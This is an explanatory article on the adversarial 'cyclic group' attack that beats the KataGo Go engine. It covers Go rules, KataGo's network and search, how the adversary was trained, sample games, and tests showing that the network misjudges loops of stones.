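# The cyclic group weakness in superhuman Go engines and what it reveals about learned concepts

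## The rules of Go and the workings of KataGo that matter here

KataGo is a free computer program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. But when its stones form a large loop, it often rates them as safe while the opponent surrounds them, and it may keep predicting a win until one move before the opponent removes the whole loop from the board. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, exposed this weakness by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs. The leading explanation is that KataGo's neural network miscounts something when stones form a loop. A few rules of Go explain what there is to count and why a miscount is so damaging.

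### Stones, liberties and capture

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid that usually measures 19 by 19. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when the opponent captures them. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, the usual method in computer matches, each side gets one point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds, and White gets a fixed bonus of about seven points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. Losing a large group is therefore ruinous. If Black loses 40 stones, Black's total drops by 40 and White's rises by 40.

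A liberty is an empty point next to a stone along a grid line, not diagonally. A lone stone has four liberties in the open, three at the edge and two in a corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. Each empty point counts once, even if it touches several stones in the chain. In the open, a chain of three stones has eight liberties if it is straight but only seven if it is bent at a right angle, because the point inside the bend touches two of the stones.

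When the opponent fills a chain's last liberty, the whole chain comes off the board. KataGo's published rules define a chain with exactly one liberty as being in atari.

Many fights in Go come down to counting. In a capturing race, two neighbouring chains of opposite colours have no other way to survive than to capture each other. Here is a small one at the edge of the board, with X for Black and O for White:

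```
O O O O X X X X
O X X X O O O X
O . . . . . . X
----- edge ----
```

The outer stones on both sides connect to safe positions. Black's three stones in the middle row have three liberties, the empty points beneath them, and White's three stones also have three. Black moves first and fills one of White's liberties, leaving two. White fills one of Black's, leaving two. Black fills another, putting White in atari, and White replies by putting Black in atari. It is now Black's turn, so Black fills White's last liberty and captures the three stones.

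If White's chain and the space under it are one point longer, White has four liberties to Black's three. Black again moves first, but White captures Black's chain on White's third move. One extra liberty reverses the result, so a player who miscounts by one may confidently play elsewhere while losing the fight.

### Eyes, life and ko

A chain can also survive by making eyes. An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, enclosed by a group's own stones. The opponent normally gains nothing by playing there, since the new stone would have no liberties. But if the eye is the group's last liberty, the move captures the group, so a single eye only delays capture. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and can't fill either while the other is open.

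Players usually reason about groups, meaning one or more chains that live or die together. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it against correct play, and dead if its owner cannot save it. A group normally lives by making two eyes, but a group with one eye or none may live by winning a capturing race against a neighbouring group. A dead group can stay on the board for a hundred moves before anyone removes it.

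The ko rule also affects these races. When a player captures a single stone and the opponent could restore the earlier position by capturing back at once, the rule forbids that immediate recapture. The opponent must first play elsewhere, ideally with a threat that demands an answer, before recapturing. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that most rule sets extend the ban to any repetition of an earlier board position, a rule called superko.

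Eyes, kos and awkward approaches can make the number of moves needed to capture a group differ from its number of liberties. KataGo's developer, David Wu, pointed this out in a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the internal workings of another Go program, Leela Zero. His example is a group with two liberties, one of them an eye and the other a point that the opponent cannot safely enter without a preparatory connection. Capturing the group takes three moves, so an expert counts three "fighting liberties". The number can even depend on which enemy group is involved in the fight. Wu expects a strong network to track something closer to this fuzzy quantity than to the literal count, so he finds it less surprising that a network might never learn a clean procedure for counting.

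### What makes a group cyclic

A cyclic group is a group whose stones form a large loop around other stones and connect back to themselves. The term is unrelated to the cyclic groups of algebra. The loop's size and contents both matter to the definition because small rings are common in Go. For example, eight stones around an empty point form a three-by-three ring, which is useful because the point is an eye. A cyclic group may span a quarter of the board or more, and it has enemy stones inside it. The enclosed area is not an eye while those stones remain, and they may also be taking away the loop's liberties from within.

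No rule of Go treats a loop differently from any other shape. To count its liberties, a player follows the chain from any stone back to the start, counting each adjacent empty point once, whether it is inside or outside the loop. An ordinary computer program does the same by keeping a list of the points it has already visited. If the loop consists of several chains, the player must also check that the opponent cannot cut them apart, as with any group. Tseng and colleagues describe cyclic shapes as easy for amateurs to learn, and they report that people who understand the attack can easily tell a novice how to defend against it.

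### The network and how information moves through it

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presents KataGo as a more efficient descendant of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. KataGo combines a neural network that evaluates a position in one pass with a search that uses those evaluations to look ahead.

For any position, the network produces several outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output gives the chances of winning and losing. The ownership output assigns every point on the board a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the player to move will own the point at the end of the game and −1 means that the opponent will. The network also predicts the final score. The ownership map is there to help training, and KataGo does not use it to choose moves. It helps because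 a wrong ownership prediction links the error to particular points on the board, information that a lost game alone does not provide. In trial runs of about two days, Wu found that dropping the ownership and score predictions slowed learning by a factor of about 1.65. The map is also useful for studying the cyclic weakness, since it shows directly which stones the network predicts will survive.

The network holds a stack of board-sized grids of numbers, called channels, and updates them at each layer. The largest network of 2019 had 256 channels. The main operation is the 3×3 convolution, which computes the new number at each point from the old numbers at that point and its eight neighbours, across all channels, using the same learned weights everywhere on the board. Information about a point can therefore spread at most one point per convolution. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*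 applies this limit to Leela Zero, whose layers come in blocks of two such convolutions, so information travels at most two points per block. The study looked at ladders, long chases across the board in which one side gives repeated atari, and found that the network determined whether a distant stone would break the ladder about as early as this limit permits.

Each of KataGo's blocks contains two 3×3 convolutions, which together extend the network's reach by two points, and the 5×5 window of the first layer adds another two. Opposite edges of a 19×19 board are 18 steps apart, so by the eighth block every point can in principle influence every other. The 2019 network had 20 blocks, and the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues attacked, which they call Latest, had 40, so both have enough reach for the full board. Counting liberties is harder, because a convolution only mixes numbers between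 neighbours and has no equivalent of the list of visited points that an ordinary counting program keeps. To count the liberties of a long chain, the network has to learn a way of passing partial counts from stone to stone that gives the correct total.

The only shortcut across the board is global pooling, which two or three of the blocks in the 2019 networks perform. The network takes the average and the maximum of certain channels over the whole board, combines them with learned weights, and adds the results to every point of the remaining channels. This lets play in one corner depend on conditions in another, which is necessary in a ko fight because the outcome depends on how many threats each side has elsewhere. Removing global pooling slowed learning by a factor of about 1.6 in Wu's trials. But an average or a maximum doesn't record which points it came from. Pooling can indicate that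 some large chain somewhere is short of liberties, but it can't add up the liberties of one particular chain unless earlier layers have already isolated that chain in its own channel.

### What the network receives and what it has to work out

KataGo does not start from the bare board. Ordinary hand-written code computes some facts about each position and hands them to the network along with the stones. Wu lists 18 input grids, each of which marks points with a one or a zero:

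| Grids | Points marked | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Points that are on the board (sizes from 9×9 to 19×19) | Raw |
| 2 | Own stones; opponent's stones | Raw |
| 5 | The last five moves | Raw |
| 3 | Stones with exactly one, two or three liberties | Computed |
| 1 | Moves that the ko or superko rule forbids | Computed |
| 3 | Stones that a ladder can capture, now and one and two turns ago | Computed |
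| 1 | Moves that catch the opponent in a ladder | Computed |
| 2 | Each side's pass-alive area | Computed |

Ten further numbers describe the komi, the rules in force and any recent passes.

The network therefore receives liberty counts only for chains with one, two or three liberties. A chain with four liberties and a chain with fourteen look identical in these three grids because neither is marked, so the network must work out higher counts from the arrangement of the stones. The code counts liberties correctly whatever the shape of the chain, so when a loop has only two left, the input includes that fact. If KataGo still rates the loop as safe, the fault lies in how the network uses the count, or in some other judgement that outweighs it.

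The pass-alive grids cover only the most extreme cases of life and death. Under KataGo's rules, a group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn. A 1976 algorithm by David Benson identifies such groups exactly. The grids do not mark the many groups that are alive only because their owner can answer each threat, so the network has to infer their status. It also has to infer where the eyes are, which chains belong together, and who is ahead in a capturing race, because no grid shows these.

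Leela Zero lacks these hand-written features. Its input consists of the stones of both sides over the last eight positions and the colour of the player to move, so its network has to infer even whether a chain is in atari. Commenting on the same study, Wu recalled known positions in which Leela Zero fails to recognise that a large group is in atari. He took this as a sign that networks learn "a bunch of heuristics on top of heuristics" rather than a general counting method, with gaps where the cases are rare. The three liberty grids prevent this failure in KataGo and help it learn. Training was slower by a factor of about 1.55 when Wu removed the game-specific inputs along with two small endgame optimisations. For chains with many liberties, though, KataGo's network has to infer the count, much as Leela Zero's does.

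### Search and self-play

The search builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. It starts from the current board and moves down through positions it has already examined. At each step it picks the move with the best combination of average evaluation and a bonus for exploration. The average covers everything examined so far beneath that move. The bonus is large when the policy output gives the move a high probability, and it shrinks as the search examines the move more often. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that evaluation enters the averages of every position along the path. After a set number of these passes, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most. The standard measure of search effort is visits, the number of positions examined before a move. One visit means no search, and the move comes straight from the policy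 output.

Search can correct the network by finding a refutation that the network's initial evaluation missed. But the search still relies on the network's evaluations, except where a line reaches the end of the game.

Training uses both parts. KataGo plays games against itself, and the network then learns to predict what happened in them. The policy output moves towards the distribution of moves that the search preferred, the value output towards the actual result, and the ownership output towards the actual owner of each point at the end. The quantity that training reduces is, in its main terms,

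$$L = 1.5\,H_{\text{result}} + H_{\text{move}} + \frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{\text{points}} H_{\text{owner}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i t_i \log p_i$$

Here b is the width of the board, and each H is a cross-entropy, which compares the network's probabilities p with the targets t over the possible outcomes i. The targets for the result and the owner of each point are what happened in the game, and the target for the move is the search's distribution over moves. Each term is large when the network gave a low probability to what occurred. Further terms deal with the score, the opponent's reply and the size of the network's weights.

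Training lowers the average of L over the positions that self-play produces, so a kind of position that almost never comes up contributes almost nothing. Wu knew that self-play covers a narrow range of positions, and he added a good deal of variety so that KataGo could cope with the mistakes and odd positions of human games. Games vary in board size, komi and rules, 5% are handicap games in which Black gets free moves at the start, and another 5% branch off into unusual openings. In 2.5% of positions, KataGo tries an alternative move. None of these measures steers play towards large loops.

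KataGo's original training run in 2019 took 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers later began contributing computing time to the training, and Wang and colleagues report that Latest was trained on 56.6 million games.

### How strong KataGo is

The evidence that KataGo is superhuman comes from its games against another program, ELF OpenGo. Facebook modeled ELF on AlphaZero, and it won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. In Wu's tests, the 2019 KataGo beat ELF in 239 of 400 games when both examined 1,600 positions per move, and KataGo's networks since then are considerably stronger.

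Wang and colleagues used this to estimate Latest's strength at different levels of search. They used Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means winning roughly nine games in ten. The best human player was rated 3845 at the time. They assumed that ELF with 80,000 visits per move would beat that player at least 90% of the time, which puts it at 4245 or more, and added 150 points for ELF's improved final version. They then used matches between KataGo networks and a trend line for the effect of search to estimate that Latest without search is about 1,657 points below that version, at 2738, the level of a weak professional. As a check, they looked at a slightly weaker network that played without search on a public Go server, where it ranked alongside Europe's top 100 players.

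Search then adds strength quickly. A playout is one walk down the search tree, and playouts are nearly the same measure as visits. With 8 playouts per move, Latest reaches a rating of about 3063, within the world's top 500. Beyond 128 playouts it passes the best humans, and with 512 its rating is about 4500, more than 600 points above theirs. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold lower, at 64 visits.

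These figures are uncertain. Twenty wins out of twenty show, at the usual 95% confidence, only that the win rate is at least about 83%, so the 90% is partly a judgement. The figures also assume that strength is transitive, meaning that if one program beats a second and the second beats a third, the first will beat the third by a predictable margin. The adversary violates that assumption by beating KataGo and losing to amateurs, though nothing suggests that ordinary games between KataGo, ELF and professionals violate it. The exact threshold hardly matters for the weakness, because the standard test of the attack gave KataGo 4,096 visits per move, 32 times the higher of the two estimates.

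## How the weakness was found and how it is exploited on the board

### What Go programmers already knew

David Wu knew that Go networks misjudge large loops before anyone had found a way to win games by exploiting the weakness. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he recalls testing ELF and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier and finding that both had great trouble with cyclic groups. Go players call the shape a two-headed dragon, and Wu lists it alongside ladders as a common misjudgement in AlphaZero-type programs. The flaw looked minor because the shape is rare. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu guessed that large loops that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. A notable case appears in top professional play only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news.

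Nobody knew that an opponent could create the situation at will. Wang and colleagues had not heard of the weakness until after they had trained a program that exploited it. Their project grew out of a different flaw, which KataGo showed in a board position that one of them, Michael Dennis, had built by hand. Black can always win that position by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them, and connecting any other two otherwise. When KataGo played both sides, Black still lost 40% of the time. In a real game, though, an opponent would have to reach such a position through legal moves, while KataGo chooses its own.

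Go programs had other known weaknesses, including ladders and a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Wu had dealt with these in KataGo by adding hand-written inputs or extra training positions. A player could also find a game that a program had lost and replay its key moves. In a comment on the same LessWrong post, Wang and colleagues said that, to their knowledge, their exploit was the first to win consistently against top programs using substantial search without repeating fixed sequences.

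### Training a program against a single opponent

The method, victim-play, modifies KataGo's own training procedure. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it learns only from positions where it was the adversary's turn, because the aim is to exploit the victim, not imitate it. The adversary can run the victim's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of KataGo can, but it has no access to the network's weights.

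The adversary's network is small, with 6 blocks and 96 channels against Latest's 40 blocks and 256 channels. It starts from random weights, which complies with the rule about access and also steers training toward finding weaknesses instead of producing a slightly better KataGo. A random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, but the ownership and score targets still provide a training signal when it loses.

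The search needed a more interesting change. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent will choose moves much as it would itself. That assumption would spoil a trap, because the imagined opponent would see the danger whenever the program itself did. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a search that treats the two players differently. When it is the adversary's turn at position x, the search follows the move to the position c that maximises

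$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

This is KataGo's usual rule, where V̄ is the average evaluation, π̂ is the probability from the adversary's policy output, S counts examined positions, and α sets the weight of exploration. On the victim's turns, the search runs the victim's network and samples a move from the probabilities in its policy output. The averages and counts leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. This is probably because the adversary's network never trains on such positions, so its evaluations of them would be unreliable.

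Suppose the victim could save a large group with one move, but its network gives that move a probability of 1%. An ordinary search that found the saving move would reject the attack. In the adversary's search, the attack succeeds in roughly 99 of every 100 continuations, so the adversary continues it.

This model of the victim is exact only if the victim plays without search, and it underestimates a victim that searches. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move would take about 2.5 million evaluations. Wang and colleagues used the version without victim search for training and for their main results.

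The last part of the method is a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers have published networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early network and move to the next when it won more than half its games. For the cyclic attack, the first victim was a network of only 6 blocks, followed by ten more networks ending with Latest, and none of them used search at this stage. Latest then played with 2 visits per move, and the number doubled at each stage up to 131,072. From the 2-visit stage onwards, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

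Gleave and colleagues had already trained adversaries against frozen opponents in 2020, using simulated robots that were weaker than humans. At about the same time as the KataGo attack, Timbers and colleagues used a similar search and curriculum in Go against a copy of AlphaZero. Their adversary won 90% of games when the victim played without search and 65% when it had 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 800-visit victim's strength was somewhere between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

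### The passing trick and the patch

The first attack, published in November 2022, exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too early rather than its weakness with cyclic groups. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo's network predicted a huge win and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The rules scored the board without removing dead stones, so KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones, and the adversary won with its corner.

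This worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after KataGo's final move that KataGo would win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86. But the adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo had 8 visits, or to 88% if the adversary used the more faithful model of the victim, and by 32 visits the attack no longer worked.

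Go players were not impressed by the result, which one described in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022) as "winning on some technicality". Human players agree on which stones are dead before they count, so the trick would fail in an ordinary game between people. Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained on these scoring rules, and that they had turned off the optional features that make it pass in a more human way. KataGo did lose under the rules it was playing by, but the players were right to want a more convincing win, since the adversary had never captured any important stones.

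Wang and colleagues then patched the victim with a few lines of ordinary code. The patched program may pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched Latest. The patch made KataGo only slightly weaker. Without search, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one, and with 2,048 visits each, it won 461. The patch was meant to force the adversary to learn "a more interesting attack", according to *Cyclic attack*, a results page from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors worked. The team trained a new adversary from random weights against patched victims, and it learned to capture loops.

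The patch also has a flaw. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so neither player should move there. A program that may not pass will eventually have to. In a separate training run that started from the weights of an early KataGo network, the adversary learned to win this way, but it lost to the unpatched Latest. Results against the patched victim alone therefore can't show that the weakness comes from KataGo rather than the patch.

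### Win rates and cost

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary against both versions. In all these games, the adversary used 600 visits per move.

| Victim's visits per move | Latest without the patch | Latest with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 of 1,000 games | 1,048 of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games | – |
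| 10 million | 72% of 50 games | – |

The adversary did slightly better against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, so the patch isn't what makes the attack work. The figures for one and ten million visits are much less precise, because with 50 games a 72% win rate is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. The drop from 97.3% is real, but the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance. Running the victim's search in up to 1,024 parallel threads, to finish those games in a reasonable time, also made KataGo somewhat weaker for a given number of visits. Even so, ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost most of the games. Looking further ahead helps KataGo, but far less than one would expect against such a weak opponent.

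Against the patched Latest at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more may even have hurt. It won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the sizes on which it built loops. One simple script, which played random moves around the edge of the board, won 45% of games against the unpatched Latest when KataGo played Black without search. But this and the other scripts did badly once KataGo had 4 visits, and they hardly ever won against the patched version.

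The games usually end with large margins because the adversary gives up most of the board to set up the capture. FAR AI published ten sample games between the adversary and the patched Latest at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5.

Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that training Latest took at least 15,881, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much compute as its victim. Most of the adversary's compute went to the late stages of the curriculum, where the victim searches heavily before each move. The adversary trained on about one million games, less than 2% of the number used to train Latest. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of Latest's compute, won 94% of games against the patched Latest at 4,096 visits.

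### A game move by move

The finished trap has three layers. In this miniature version, X marks Black, the victim, and O marks White, the adversary. The outer White stones connect to safe positions.

```
O O O O O O O
O X X X X X O
O X . O O X O
O X O . O X O
O X O O . X O
O X X X X X O
O O O O O O O
```

Black's 16 stones form a loop with White stones inside and outside it. The loop has two liberties, the empty points at the upper left and lower right of the enclosed area. Black can't play on the empty point in the middle, because that stone would have no liberties. If Black fills one of the loop's liberties, White fills the other and captures the loop. If Black plays elsewhere, White needs two moves to capture the loop, but Black can't prevent it. In a real game, the loop is larger and White builds the layers from the inside out.

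Kellin Pelrine, who co-wrote the study and is a strong amateur player ranked 6 dan, annotated a typical game. According to FAR AI's *Game analysis*, the victim, the patched Latest, played Black with 1,600 visits, and the adversary, a version from shortly before the end of training, played White with 600.

White played badly from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human playing Black would have had a large advantage.

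At move 20, White began to build the bait, a small group in one quarter of the board. Its shape, a "square four", normally counts as dead because its eye space is a two-by-two block that doesn't divide into two eyes. Elsewhere, White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps later. Where Black is already strong, KataGo often doesn't answer White's moves directly, so White can place stones there undisturbed.

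At move 74, White started to use the supposedly dead stones. Black's stones in the upper left had formed an isolated group around them, and over more than a hundred moves White closed a second ring around the outside. An experienced player would normally respond well before the ring closed.

Move 189 was Black's last chance to save the group. Pelrine marks one point that would have saved it and kept a huge lead, and he says there were several straightforward ways to do so. Even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one, but KataGo played elsewhere. The loop was still one stone short of closing, and Pelrine thinks the network probably treats a near-loop like this as complete. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

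Pelrine also studied ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them, it had set up a loop, or a loop with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the loop at once or on its next turn, but it let KataGo rescue the group. In some of these, the adversary's search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend, because it modelled KataGo as playing without search. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the outer ring by capturing some of its stones or by connecting to another group. These six games are weak evidence that KataGo detected the threat, because most of the moves were ones that any player with a large lead might make to tidy up the position.

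### How the attack developed during training

To see how the adversary came to use loops, an expert on the team looked at games from about ten points in its 545-million-step training. For each point, the expert looked at five games against each of four victims, all with the passing patch: a very early KataGo network, a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, Latest without search, and Latest with 4,096 visits.

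At first, the adversary beat only the earliest network, and the expert found no consistent plan in those wins. That network often misjudged liberties in many kinds of position, so the adversary didn't need a special shape to beat it.

By about 220 million steps, the adversary was beating both later networks when they played without search. It let the victim form a very large group with few liberties, then surrounded it with kos and single White stones in atari. The victim often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, which let White capture everything on the next turn. The large group was sometimes a loop but more often not. This attack won almost no games against Latest with 4,096 visits, probably because the victim could usually still save itself until just before the capture, and a short search is enough to find a loss that close.

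Oddly, the adversary's results against the weakest network got worse at this stage. The expert attributes this to the early network playing many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, as human beginners do. The adversary's loose stones in atari gave the network many easy captures, some of which happened to rescue its large group.

From about 270 million steps, loops became the adversary's main method, but it struggled against a searching victim until nearly 500 million steps. Its wins against Latest with 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between the victim's last chance to save the game and the capture, and many of its traps still left fewer. Towards the end of training, the adversary set up loops with longer gaps, and its win rate against strong search rose.

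This history makes the discovery of the loop look less like luck. The adversary had already been winning by attacking large groups that the network misjudged, and it moved to cyclic groups as its opponents became harder to beat. However, this explanation is one expert's reading of only five games for each victim at each stage.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

The adversary was still a poor Go player. Tony Wang, the study's first author and a novice player, beat the final cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games included in FAR AI's *Human games*. The team also let the public play against it on the KGS Go server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it was ranked at around 17 kyu. Kyu grades count down to 1 as players improve, so 17 kyu is a novice rank.

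Against humans, the adversary's search still assumed that its opponent was Latest without search, so it predicted the wrong moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of its human opponents would have helped much, because the adversary often fails even against other versions of KataGo. A program that beats KataGo but loses to a beginner must be winning by some means other than being stronger at Go overall. This matters for interpreting the win rates, because someone could in principle beat KataGo by training a stronger Go program more efficiently, and that would reveal nothing about a specific flaw.

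Humans can use the attack too. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move without computer assistance. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on KGS, and beat it again after giving it nine free stones at the start. In the game he lost, he captured the loop, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Less expert players have also had some success. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one posted a win against a KataGo program limited to 50 playouts, and in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, gennan mentions a player ranked only 5 kyu who succeeded.

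## What KataGo misjudges, and why searching ahead often fails to correct it

### Near-certain of winning until the capture

KataGo estimates its chance of winning on every turn. Wang and colleagues tracked these estimates in games between the cyclic adversary and Latest with 4,096 visits per move. In games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the adversary captured the loop.

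For comparison, the researchers ran the same check on games that KataGo played against itself. They measured the cross-entropy error used in training, which is 0.69 for an even guess about the winner, 0.01 for a prediction that gives the right player a 99% chance, and 4.6 for one that gives the wrong player a 99% chance. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's average error stayed above the self-play level for most of the game and came close to it only 40 to 50 moves before the end. This fits with KataGo's confidence collapsing just before the capture, because play often continues for a while afterwards.

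In one randomly chosen game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimate changed much more slowly and was less confident. Its network is far smaller than KataGo's, but it had trained on games of this kind. Its steadier estimates suggest that a network of the same general type can learn to judge at least the loops it meets often.

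Pelrine's games show the same delay without an adversarial program on the other side. In one of his wins against JBXKata005, the loop could no longer escape capture at move 189, although it still had several liberties. The program played on and resigned at move 237, after the capture.

### Cutting the loop

The games contain surrounded stones, long capturing races, kos, liberties in unusual places and boards that look nothing like normal play. Any of these might cause KataGo's errors, and the games alone aren't enough to tell which. Researchers can test each feature separately by editing a position so that only that feature changes and then running the network on it again.

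Wu described such edits in reply to a commenter on LessWrong. The commenter doubted that a faulty liberty count could fully explain the error, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group. In Wu's position A, a group loops around enemy stones and links back to itself. In positions B and C, a group still surrounds enemy stones but doesn't link back. KataGo consistently misjudges positions like A but has no trouble with positions like B and C. This holds whether most of the group's liberties lie outside it or between it and the stones it surrounds.

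It may seem impossible to cut a loop without letting the inner stones out. The miniature loop from the previous section shows how it works. On the right, a White stone replaces the lower-left corner of Black's ring:

```
closed loop            loop cut at one corner

O O O O O O O          O O O O O O O
O X X X X X O          O X X X X X O
O X . O O X O          O X . O O X O
O X O . O X O          O X O . O X O
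O X O O . X O          O X O O . X O
O X X X X X O          O O X X X X O
O O O O O O O          O O O O O O O
```

The Black stones on either side of the new White stone touch only diagonally, so they now connect only through the rest of the chain. The new stone also touches the inner White stones only diagonally, so those stones are still shut in. Go players call this two-by-two arrangement a crosscut. Black's remaining 15 stones still form one chain with the same two liberties, and White still needs two moves to capture it. The chain no longer forms a closed loop, but nothing else that matters to the fight has changed. Real loops are larger and less regular, but the same method works on them.

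Wu's edits rule out enclosure as the cause, because B and C also contain surrounded groups. They also rule out interior liberties, because KataGo misjudges A and gets B and C right whichever side the liberties are on. In the thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu adds that long capturing races and kos can also be hard for Go programs, but that neither is the problem here. His account is informal. He says the error disappears "across many positions" when he breaks the loop, but gives no count.

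Wang and colleagues tested the point more strictly with matched pairs of positions, which they evaluated without search. They built the first pair by hand, with few moves available. Swapping the colours of two adjacent stones closes or breaks the loop, but leaves the score, the life or death of every group, the liberty count of every stone and the best next moves unchanged. The second pair comes from a game between one of the authors and KataGo, and differs in the colour of a single stone. This can alter the score by a point at most, which doesn't affect who is winning, and the other properties stay the same. In both pairs, the group is dead whether or not it forms a loop, but many KataGo networks evaluate the two boards very differently.

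These pairs greatly strengthen the case that races and kos don't explain KataGo's misjudgments. Both boards in a pair contain the same race with the same number of liberties on each side, so the length of the race can't explain why the evaluations differ. The best moves are also the same, so a ko that mattered on one board would matter on the other. The pairs are also evidence against the idea that KataGo errs just because the boards look strange, since changing one stone barely changes how strange a board looks.

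In a third pair, moving one stone by a single space determines whether the loop is closed, but the group is alive and KataGo is winning in both versions. If KataGo overrates a loop that happens to be safe, it still judges the outcome correctly, so the game's result doesn't reveal the mistake. In a fourth pair, the loop is already broken and the change is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues used this pair as a control when they compared activity inside the network.

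The evidence from the pairs is narrow. Only the first two have a reported change in evaluation. The authors chose them to display the effect and describe its size in words rather than figures. The claim also covers "many" networks, not all. The conclusion is convincing because the hand-built board, the real game and Wu's separate tests all point to the same feature. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero, and all three misjudged loops in both their choice of moves and their predicted winner.

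The loop doesn't have to be complete for KataGo to make the error. In the annotated game, it still lacked a stone when KataGo missed its last chance to save the group. In the edits, however, removing one stone corrects the error. The difference is probably in what occupies the gap. In a crosscut, an enemy stone there prevents the loop from closing, while the gap in a near-loop is empty and the owner can still fill it. Strong players routinely treat two groups as connected when the opponent can't keep them apart, and a network that had learned the same habit would treat many near-loops as loops. That is a guess, though, and the network doesn't treat the two cases identically, because its internal activity differs between the closed and open versions of the third pair.

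### How the search inherits the error

Searching ahead often fails to correct KataGo's misjudgment of a loop because the search relies on the network both to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions, and the misjudgment distorts both. The search can fail even though the danger is often only a few moves away and the remedy is simple. For several later versions of the attack, Tseng and colleagues note that a human could capture the group inside the loop before losing the loop itself. The inner group has few liberties and cannot defend itself.

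At each step of a playout, KataGo's search applies the same rule that the adversary uses on its own turns. In Wu's version, it follows the move c with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

V is again the average evaluation, which here ranges from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). P is the policy probability, and N is the number of playouts that have gone through a move. An untried move has no average, so KataGo instead uses the value of the current position minus 0.2 times the square root of the total policy probability of the moves already tried.

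Suppose KataGo must save its loop this move or lose it. For simplicity, suppose it has only two moves to consider, one that saves the loop and one that takes a large point elsewhere. The network wrongly rates the loop as safe, so its policy gives the saving move a probability of 0.5% and the other move 99.5%. It evaluates the position after the move elsewhere at 0.98, or a 99% chance of winning, when the correct value is −1. These numbers are invented, but the formula and its constants are Wu's.

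The saving move starts with a stand-in value of 0.98 − 0.2 × √0.995, or about 0.78. After 400 playouts, all of them through the move elsewhere, the two scores are

$$\text{elsewhere: } 0.98 + 1.1 \times 0.995 \times \tfrac{20}{401} \approx 1.03 \qquad \text{saving: } 0.78 + 1.1 \times 0.005 \times 20 \approx 0.89$$

The search therefore continues with the move elsewhere. The gap shrinks slowly as the exploration bonus for the saving move grows, but after 1,600 playouts the move elsewhere still scores 1.007 and the saving move 1.001. The search first tries the saving move shortly before playout 1,700, so a search limited to 1,600 would never try it.

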